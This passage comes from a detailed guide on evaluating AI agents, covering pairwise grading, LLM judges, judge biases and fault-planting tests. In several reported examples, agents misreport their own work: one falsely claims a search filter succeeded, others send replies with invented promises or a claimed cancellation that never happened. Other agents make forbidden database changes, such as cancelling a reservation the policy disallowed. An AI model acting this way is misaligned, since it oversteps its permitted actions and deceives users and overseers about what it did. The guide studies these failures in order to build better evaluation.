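Comparing outputs in pairs was more accurate than using rubrics on both measures and took less than half the time. All eight model judges also favoured the higher level more often with pairs than with rubrics.

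The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgement. With three levels and no ties, a task's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two levels changes it a lot. Each task's correlation also combines the verdicts of many lawyers, with about 17 for each pair of levels. If each verdict is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. An evaluator who uses only one lawyer should expect accuracy closer to 67%.

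The rubrics may have been a poor match for the differences the prompts created. In about three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, outputs from two different levels got the same points. In a sample of 84 rubric items, 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but mostly completeness, so a lawyer using the rubric would have had few chances to reward better reasoning or nuance. A different rubric might have done better, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that pairs would beat every rubric.

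Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a grader who always chose the longer document would have scored nearly perfectly. To test how much this mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept each excellent output but replaced its competitor with a new version longer than the excellent one. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000.

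The excellent outputs had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and won only 43.7% afterwards. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of length, L, and of everything else, Q, from two equations:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

These give 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, with a wide margin of error (about 44% to 94%). Without the length effect, the excellent outputs would win about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics in the main study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the follow-up used a different mix of pairs and did not test rubrics. Still, much of the apparent advantage of comparing in pairs could come from a preference for longer documents.

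The longer versions may also have been better in substance. A legal memo often needs more words to cover exceptions, and a model asked to write three times as much may add useful analysis. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for better substance from a bias towards length.

The design may also have favoured overall impressions because the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, so a grader could sense the difference almost anywhere in the document. Real reports are often uneven. A bus report, for example, might have excellent sources and a wrong cost table. Yang and colleagues tried mixed quality levels with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparing pairs kept a similar advantage, 58% to 45%. They did not repeat this test with lawyers. They also did not ask any grader to say where an output had failed, so their results don't show whether comparing pairs helps to locate a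 fault.

### When to use pairs

Pairwise comparison suits decisions that depend on ranking, such as whether to replace the current version of an agent with a new one. It is especially useful when experts recognise good work but struggle to write down what makes it good. Yang and colleagues' results support this use, provided the evaluator checks that the winning reports aren't simply longer.

A verdict alone doesn't show why one output was chosen, how good either output is, or where the worse one went wrong. The evaluator can recover some of this by asking for a written reason with each verdict. Comparing outputs with a reference report that the transport office has already accepted gives some idea of absolute quality, but an essential requirement still needs its own check.

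Comparing pairs can also help find a weak stage if graders compare intermediate work, such as two agents' source lists, and then compare reports written from the same set of facts.

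## Using a language model as the judge

Grading one model's work in GDPval took about 2,000 hours of expert time, and few evaluators can spend that long on every new version of an agent. Most use a language model as the judge instead. They have to decide what evidence to give it and what question to ask it, then compare its verdicts with people's.

### What the judge sees

A judge that sees only the finished bus report can assess its coverage, reasoning and prose, but can't tell whether a cost matches its source. The trace lets the judge compare the cost with the page the agent fetched. A reference, such as a company's refund policy or a report the transport office has already accepted, gives the judge a standard to apply. The state of the environment, such as a database or a folder of files, is evidence of what the agent changed.

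Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs of web-browsing agents, then tested 12 judges built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their main measure was precision, the share of the runs passed by a judge that experts also passed. GPT-4o mini reached 64.5% with a screenshot of the final web page, 61.5% with a text outline of the page, and 62.1% with both. With neither, it reached 60.7% from the agent's reasoning and actions alone.

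The kind of evidence a judge sees can matter more than the amount. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked judges which of two websites better met a request. GPT-4.1's agreement with experts fell by about 10 points without the source code, but by less than 1 without the screenshots. The researchers also tried a judge that used the agent UI-TARS-1.5 to click through the sites. In 502 tests of single features, it recognised 70% of the working features, compared with 90% for GPT-4.1 reading only the code. It was right more often when it reported that a feature worked (82% against 72%), but it sometimes failed a good site because it couldn't navigate it.

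An evaluator should also read the exact text that reaches the judge, because software often shortens long traces. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested customer-service agents, and in some runs a second model checked each database change before it was made. In one run, this checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared 950 characters into a tool result, but the software had cut off every message at 800 characters.

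### The question, the scale and repeated calls

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time and when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The evaluator can also check the written reasoning. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a second model decides whether the reasoning supports each verdict.

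Judging an agent's process can be harder than judging its success. Lù and colleagues also had their own judges check whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions with possible side effects or got stuck in a loop. Only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's warnings about side effects were right. Its warnings about loops were mostly right, but it missed 41% to 83% of the loops, depending on what it was shown of the final page.

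Yes-or-no items seem safer than a rating scale. When Li and colleagues had judges grade one website at a time, a list of yes-or-no items matched the experts much better than five-point ratings did. Comparing two sites side by side worked better still, beating separate ratings by about 8 points on average. In that format, asking only for a preference worked about as well as supplying criteria. A rating also needs a cut-off to count as a pass. One judge in AgentRewardBench passed any run it rated 4 or 5 out of 5. It passed 82% of the successful runs, but almost half of the runs it passed were failures.

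Evaluators often call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three calls is wrong only about 10% of the time. But a judge that misunderstands a refund policy will probably misunderstand it on every call, in which case a majority vote doesn't correct the error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which two small models scored each response three times, therefore reports consistency separately from agreement with people.

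### Checking the judge against people

To validate a judge, at least two people should grade the same sample of work without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator should keep the graders' first verdicts, which show how much they agree before discussion. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how robots and similar systems respond to danger, measures human agreement from the experts' first verdicts and then compares judges with the verdicts the experts settled on.

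Suppose people and a judge both grade 100 runs of an agent:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| People fail | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 runs, or 80%. That sounds respectable, but a judge that passed every run would also score 80%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by estimating how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts at random:

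chance agreement = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

kappa = (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

Kappa doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes, so the evaluator should publish the whole table. This judge passes 75 of the 80 good runs (94%) but also 15 of the 20 bad ones, so it misses three quarters of the failures. It would also understate progress. If a new version of the agent succeeded in 90 runs out of 100 instead of 80, the judge, at the same rates, would pass about 92 instead of 90, and a gain of 10 points would look like a gain of 2.

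Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 83% of good runs and 15% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the judge's precision is about 70%, roughly the best that Lù and colleagues found. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the same judge's precision is about 96%.

Twenty failures are also too few to estimate the miss rate well, and the margin of error here is about ±19 points. When failures are rare, labelling more runs at random finds them slowly. Im instead sampled runs based partly on how the automatic graders had disagreed, then weighted the results to represent the full set.

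Current judges can do much better than the one in the example. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, uses GPT-6.1 Sol with narrowly worded criteria. The judge agreed with the annotators on 89.9% of 278 decisions where they had reached a consensus, with a kappa of 0.75. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had marked as failed. Its weak point was false alarms about safety. Annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it reported.

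### A consistent judge that passed almost everything

Im's study shows how much a judge's consistency and correctness can differ. It used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a company's database. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled 90 airline and retail tasks in a total of 2,160 runs. The benchmark's state-based scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and tool calls and graded each run twice.

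The judge repeated its verdict in 98.2% of runs but agreed with state-based scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed under state-based scoring. Kappa between the judge and state-based scoring, calculated from Im's counts, is about 0.07. The high consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the judge passed about 96% of all runs, and two sets of random verdicts with a similar pass rate would match about 90% of the time.

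To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden write, meaning it changed the database when it should have refused. In one, the agent politely cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The main judge passed all 11. Im then repeated the grading with complete transcripts, stronger judges and the company's policy document, and compared the results with a rule that uses no model. The rule checks only whether the task called for a write and whether one happened.

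| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| State-based scoring | 0 | 9 |

The rule caught all 11 forbidden writes partly because of how Im defined them. Im counted a write as forbidden only where the annotators judged the decision wrong and the benchmark expected no write, and the rule fails every run with an unexpected write. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and state-based scoring caught 40. Most of the runs the rule missed needed a write, but the agent made one with the wrong content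 or at the wrong time.

The rule also uses part of the answer, because the benchmark stores whether each task calls for a write. Im did not give any of the judges this information. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request. That would work for questions about opening hours, which should never change the database. Cancellations are harder because the right decision depends on the fare and the timing, so the company would need a program to check whether each customer qualifies.

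### Why the two standards disagree

Part of the gap between the judge and state-based scoring comes from evidence the judge lacks. It can't know that a cancellation was forbidden without the policy, or what the final database should contain without the stored answer. But missing information doesn't explain most of GPT-4.1 mini's errors, because adding the policy and the complete transcript barely changed its verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with the same evidence. Given the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures, so it had become stricter without getting better at telling good runs from bad ones.

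The two graders also measure different things. The judge assesses whether the recorded conversation dealt with the request, while state-based scoring checks whether the outcome matches one stored answer, which can be wrong or too narrow. State-based scoring differed from the human labels for task correctness in an estimated 18% of all runs, and it wrongly failed runs more often than it wrongly passed them. The 56.2% figure therefore doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. But the judge did hardly any better against the human labels. It agreed with them on 58.4% of runs, and passing every run would have scored 56.8%.

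The human labels have limits too. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same organisation. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly but only 0.31 on whether it had followed the policy, even after they met to agree on criteria. On policy compliance, none of the graders did better than a rule that labelled every run compliant.

A judge's answers can match a database well when the question is narrower. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) had a judge decide whether two runs of a task were equivalent, then compared its answers with the database for 1,365 pairs. When the judge called two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs. The comparison left out pairs in which neither run reached the correct state, so it doesn't show how well the judge would compare two failures.

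### Known biases

Position bias is the easiest to measure. Li and colleagues asked three judges to choose between two websites, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on about 17% of pairs, nearly always because it chose whichever site came second. DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards the first site, and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little preference for either position. Swapping the order changed each judge's overall agreement with experts by less than a point, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

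Recording a tie when the two orders conflict doesn't fully solve this. Li and colleagues found that conflicts were no more common on pairs the experts had called ties than on other pairs. Some pairs recorded as ties will therefore really differ, so it is worth having a person review a sample of them.

Li and colleagues mention length bias as a known problem but measure only position bias. JudgmentBench suggests length bias could be large, since lawyers' preferences reversed when the weaker document became the longer one. An evaluator can test a judge for this bias by padding reports without adding facts and counting how often the padded versions win. An evaluator can also correct for length statistically, as Arena's style control does.

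Judges can also favour their own work. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge from a different developer reduces the risk, as does a panel from several developers. The bias doesn't always appear, though. On one set of web tasks in AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o as the judge gave the agent built on GPT-4o a success rate of 50.0% and the one built on Qwen2.5-VL 52.6%. Experts put them at 42.3% and 33.3%. GPT-4o overestimated its own agent by 7.7 points and the other by 19.3, and so ranked them in the wrong order.

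When a language model judges an agent, its most serious bias may be a tendency to accept the agent's claims. In one run described by Lù and colleagues, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put it in the basket and reported that it had found the right product, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

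One remedy is to hide the agent's reasoning and closing summary, and show the judge only the actions and their results. The evaluator can also require the judge to quote the tool result that proves each claim, such as an order confirmation. A program should check any claim it can, though programs also make mistakes. In AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own checks reached 83.8% precision, well above any judge's, but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check required the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer.

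### Judgements that are hard for people too

RubricEval tests how well models judge whether a response meets a single criterion. Pan and colleagues had four models assess responses against criteria that people had written or checked, and discarded every case on which all four initially agreed. The four models then looked at each disputed criterion on its own, and if they now agreed, the case went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two models reviewed their arguments, and the case went into a hard set if those two agreed. The benchmark has 2,034 easy cases and 1,452 hard ones.

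The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that were not. Guessing scores 50%, and the judge in the example with 100 runs would score 59%. On the easy set, GPT-4o scored 84.4%. These are some of the scores on the hard set:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% |
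| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

o3's first place needs a caveat, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were the two models that settled the labels on the hard set. In a sample of 160 cases from both sets, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so small differences near the top mean little. The scores also say little about ordinary criteria, since the benchmark contains only cases on which models disagreed.

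An evaluator can also use that selection method by running several different judges, accepting unanimous verdicts and sending the rest to people. On 506 cases that people had labelled, the four models' verdict was 96.6% accurate when they all agreed, but a majority vote was only 69.5% accurate when they didn't. The method won't catch errors that all the judges share.

In WebDevJudge, GPT-4.1 was the best judge, agreeing with the experts' preferences on 70.3% of 654 pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.2%, GPT-4o 67.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.8%, compared with 84.6% for people. All of these models are more than a year old. The human verdicts also depended on the grading method. The pairs came from a public voting site. When two experts regraded 100 of them without a rubric, they matched the original votes only 53% of the time and each other 65% of the time. With a rubric for each request, the experts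 agreed on about 90%. A judge that predicts the experts' verdicts well may therefore predict ordinary users' votes badly.

Judges have done worst on research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time. Of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with 60% of the choices. The others, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

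Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points, although the scores average over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

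The researchers whose preferences served as the human standard agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their scores in pairs. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence, and higher still for pairs of proposals with a large gap in scores. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading the proposals. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

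## Planting faults to test whether a score notices them

Experts often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better, so their verdicts are an unreliable standard for testing a judge. An evaluator can avoid this problem by deliberately making one version worse. For example, they can take a bus report that the transport office has accepted, change one running cost in the agent's table of extracted facts, and score both versions. If the altered version doesn't score lower, the score can't be used to detect that kind of extraction failure. Software engineers have long tested their test suites similarly, by inserting small bugs and counting how many the tests catch.

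If planting a fault lowers the score, the score responds to that fault, but a low score on a new report may still not reveal which stage failed.

### The procedure

1. Choose good runs and confirm that they don't already contain the fault.
2. Insert one fault at one known step, keeping the edit small and plausible.
3. Decide whether later steps should reflect the fault.
4. Have the same judge score the original and the faulty version in separate calls.
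5. Repeat this for each stage and report the results by stage.

The third decision is whether the final report should repeat the planted error. If the cost table is wrong but the report still gives the right cost, a judge may notice the contradiction without knowing which figure is correct. If the report repeats the wrong cost, the test is closer to a real extraction error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted faults in the runs of agents that work with health records, and updated the final answer whenever it mentioned the changed value.

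With 50 planted faults at a stage, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so a handful of faults per stage is too few to estimate the rate well.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, offers nine edits for traces, all simple enough for a program to make:

- change the value of one argument in a tool call
- remove a required argument
- add a nonsense argument
- replace a tool's name with another from the same trace
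- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- delete a step from the middle
- corrupt the result that a tool returned
- cut the run off halfway
- pad the run with repeated steps

The last edit makes the run longer as well as worse, so it also tests whether judges prefer longer runs. KC has published results only for faults in ordinary text, so the list can suggest ideas but doesn't show how well judges read traces. The edits need checking because deleting a redundant step could improve a run.

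### Keeping other clues out

An edit can change more than the evaluator intended. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) used models to write false answers in Turkish and tested whether judges could tell them from true ones. One judge seemed to do 32 points worse in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and Ballı had a detailed explanation for it. Reading the items revealed that a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter replies had cut off the false answers after a few words. About 12% of the false answers were identical to the true ones. The gap disappeared once Ballı corrected the limit.

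A program can compare each edited text with its original and catch edits that changed nothing. For other problems, someone has to read a sample. If a share p of the items is bad, the number to read for a 99% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This comes to 13 items if 30% are bad and 44 if 10% are bad. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each generation method.

Some clues to a planted error are hard to see even on a close reading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a benchmark in which judges must find the planted error in a run. They trained a simple classifier to score each step by its words alone, without reference to other steps. In the two agent systems that recorded reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, reading whole runs from one of these systems, found it in only 58.8%. In that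 system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's answers scored nearly 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points, so they had not been relying on the clue.

An evaluator can run the same check by training a word classifier on some of the faulty steps and testing it on the rest. If the classifier does well, a judge could also do well without understanding the run.

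Harmless edits are another useful control. Ghafouri made 60 versions of good runs with harmless changes, such as reordered fields in a request or an extra zero at the end of a decimal. A judge that flags these about as often as real faults is reacting to the presence of an edit, whether or not it does any harm.

### Faults in research runs and reports

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on research agents in *Time to REFLECT*. A language model planted one fault in each of 472 traces or reports, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators then checked that the fault was present, that the original didn't contain it, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. They agreed closely (kappa 0.86). The judges scored the original and edited versions separately.

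| Location of the fault | Pairs | Kinds of fault | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | Repeated searches, shallow reflection, omitted evidence, invented evidence | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | Wrong tool, dropped constraint, wrong argument, irrelevant result, wrong source, unsupported fact | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | Gaps in coverage, drift from the topic, wrong citations, missing evidence, invented facts, poor expression, incoherence | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

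The same judge could score much higher on one kind of fault than on another. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% on tool use but 19.3% on reasoning, and Qwen3-32B scored 39.5% on reports but 0% on reasoning. All 14 models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

The planted faults also vary in importance. One replaces "selenate" with "selenite", a different compound, which makes a claim about fertiliser false. Another changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about differential equations. A grader who gives a long report the same mark despite one grammatical slip has arguably done nothing wrong, but the benchmark counts the unchanged mark as a miss.

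### How to count ties

In REFLECT, a judge is right about a pair only if it gives the original a strictly higher score. Ties count as misses, so random scoring can get less than 50%. Suppose a judge overlooks every fault and gives each version a 7 or an 8 at random. The two versions tie half the time and the original scores higher a quarter of the time, so the judge's accuracy is 25%. A judge that gives everything a 7 has an accuracy of 0%. Qwen3-32B's 0% on reasoning therefore probably reflects ties rather than a preference for faulty runs.

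Other studies count ties differently. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) give half a point for a tie in *When Rubrics Fail*, and KC leaves ties out. Suppose that in 100 pairs a judge scores the original higher 40 times, ties 50 times and scores the faulty version higher 10 times. Its accuracy is 40% under REFLECT's rule, 65% under Farrow and colleagues' and 80% under KC's. Publishing the numbers of wins, ties and losses lets readers calculate accuracy under any of these rules.

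REFLECT's rule of counting ties as misses suits the question of whether an overall score reveals a failure, because a tie means the score did not fall. But the rule penalises coarse scales, because a judge may notice a small fault and still find the next mark down too harsh. When judges in REFLECT rated a whole trace without a rubric, they gave one mark from 1 to 10. With the rubric, the score was the average of four marks from 1 to 5, which has 17 possible values. The finer scale makes ties less likely, so it may account for some of the rubric's apparent benefit. The rubric helped all four judges tested both ways on reports, but the results on reasoning were mixed. GPT-5.4's accuracy on whole traces rose from 22.9% to 37.1%, while Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single steps fell from 34.3% to 21.4%.

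Ties can also come from what a rubric leaves out. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in medical answers and scored them with the rubrics of HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the score often stayed the same, because no criterion covered the fact that was now wrong. In a separate test with very specific rubrics, removing the criteria that checked facts raised ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

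An evaluator can instead measure how far the score falls on average, since a grader may reasonably pass over some flaws. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) breaks the logic of good papers and measures how much more critical the automatic reviews become on average.

### Judging the whole run or one step

Wang, He and colleagues also had four judges score only the step or passage where the fault was. These are the results with a rubric:

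| Judge | Reasoning: whole trace | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole text | Report: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Local judging did better in every case, and also when the judges had no rubric. A finer scale doesn't explain the gain on reasoning, because the rubric for a single step has three marks, each from 1 to 5, and so only 13 possible averages, compared with 17 for a whole trace.

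The local judge had a large advantage because it didn't have to find the fault. Its prompt contained the trace up to the edited step and asked for a score for that step alone. Someone evaluating a new run doesn't know which step, if any, is faulty, so they would have to score every step. If a run has 20 steps and the judge wrongly marks down 5% of good steps, 64% of faultless runs will have at least one step marked down. Scoring each step together with everything before it also means processing about ten times as much text as reading the run once. The 55.7% is therefore the judge's accuracy when it is given the right step to score. The two prompts also used different criteria, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from scoring one step at a time.

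In tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the whole run worked better for shallow reflection and drift from the topic. In one example of shallow reflection, a user wanted studies of young men's colour preferences in clothing. The original agent noted that its first search had been too broad and listed better terms to try. In the edited version, it only restated the goal. That step is clear and relevant when read alone, but the whole run makes it easier to see that the agent has learned nothing from its search. The test may also have made this fault easier to spot in the full trace, because it left the next steps unchanged and they no longer followed from the reflection.

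Drift can be just as hard to notice when checking one passage at a time. In a report on what leads Ethiopian universities to adopt digital tools, the planted fault replaced a sentence about institutions' readiness with one about how badly designed learning software overwhelms students. The new sentence reads well and concerns a related subject, but it doesn't help answer the question. In a report meant to compare costs, a well-sourced paragraph on how quiet electric buses are could pass every local check. An answer check on the report's figures wouldn't catch it either.

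Both results rest on small samples, 40 pairs for shallow reflection and 30 for drift. The results for the individual faults on which local judging did better are about as uncertain. Still, a report can fail its reader even when every paragraph is sound, so an evaluator who grades steps separately should also have a person or an LLM judge read the whole report.

### Why recall misleads

Many tests ask the judge whether a run is faulty instead of asking for a score. Recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, is not enough on its own to evaluate such a judge, because a judge that flags every run has perfect recall.

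Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how far recall can mislead. The test uses a simulated support desk where an agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, and then either issue the correct refund or pass the case on. A script produces correct runs, and a program plants one fault at a time and replays the tool calls. The 400 labelled runs comprise 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six faults:

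- looking up the order again instead of reading the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- refunding without checking eligibility
- refunding the wrong amount
- stopping early
- adding an invented promise to the reply

The first four leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

One judge, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged 45% of the faulty runs that still ended in the correct refund or referral, but also 33% of the clean runs, so the 45% probably overstates how many of the hidden faults it detected.

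Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A value of 1 means that the judge flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 means that the faults make no difference to how often it flags a run. Mohammadi could compare 167 of the faulty runs with a correct outcome. In 117 of these pairs the reply was identical, so the judge gave both versions the same verdict. In the other 50, it flagged only the faulty version 10 times and only the original twice. The paired discrimination is

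(10 − 2) ÷ 167 = 0.048

Nearly all of the 45% recall therefore came from the judge flagging certain replies whether or not the run had a fault. An 8-billion-parameter judge that was given every step was a more extreme case. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99% and its paired discrimination was about zero.

### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

Mohammadi then varied the evidence and the instruction separately for the larger judge, this time comparing all 300 faulty runs with their originals.

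| Evidence | Instruction | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

The zeros in the first two rows are expected, because no judge can detect a fault that leaves the evidence it sees unchanged. Showing the judge every step raised discrimination on these faults to 0.69, even though its task was still to assess the reply. It caught every refund made without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount. Telling it to check each step raised discrimination to 1.00, because it then also caught the repeated lookups and the remaining requests for an invented product. Unlike the local judge in REFLECT, this judge had to find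 the faulty step itself, so checking each step can help even without a hint about where to look.

That attention didn't extend to the reply. There were four invented promises. In the original test, the judge that checked each step caught the promise of a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no step mentioned one. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run.

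Ghafouri repeated the comparison with six judges and 416 faults in health-record tasks. These are the averages when the judges had to examine each step:

| Evidence | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the records returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
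| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The records made a large difference, while the agent's own reasoning added nothing and may have made false answers more convincing. Asking judges to examine each step, instead of asking for an overall verdict, mattered much less than in Mohammadi's test. It changed discrimination by at most 0.10, and that largest change was for the worse. There is therefore better support for showing judges the records than for telling them to go step by step.

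Ghafouri's judges also caught a failure that the benchmark's answer check missed. In 38 runs, the agent ordered treatment or tests without first looking up a laboratory result it needed. The answer check passed all 38, while a majority of the judges flagged 95% of them. The answer check did better when the agent misreported a value from the record, catching all 60 of these faults, while a majority of the judges caught 35%. A review of 40 verdicts that a run was safe found nine whose explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

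A rule-based program that checked the steps caught 71% of all the faults. Flagging a run when either the program or a majority of judges flagged it raised this to 97%. Programs work especially well when someone can state the rule in advance. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program caught all 553 faults planted in the evidence for research claims, while two model judges given the same evidence caught 61.8% and 57.7%.

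### Planted faults and natural ones

Real failures may look different from planted ones. Mohammadi also let a model handle 60 support cases without planting any faults. A program found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too soon, though it couldn't detect two of the six kinds of fault. The judge that saw and checked every step flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the planted version, the agent told the customer it was still looking into the request, whereas in the 7 natural failures the judge missed, the agent's reply sounded as if it had resolved the case.

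Natural faults aren't always harder to find than planted ones. Xu and Gao compared 108 planted and 55 natural failures from another benchmark, AFTraj. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 48.1% of the planted failures and 54.5% of the natural ones. A word classifier's score fell from 65.7% on the planted failures to 20.0% on the natural ones, which suggests that it relied on the wording of the planted errors. But the two groups also contained different kinds of task. Among agent tasks alone, the classifier's gap shrank to 12.5 points and could have been due to chance.

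Planted faults may still be good enough for ranking models. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that trace faults in data systems to their cause. Three models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on ten real incidents, although the best model found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones. The two sets had little else in common, since nearly all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), automatic monitors did no better than chance at ranking 11 natural failures and caught only one of three invented figures.

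Faults are also far more common in a planted test than in normal use. Ghafouri estimates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of real runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were faulty.

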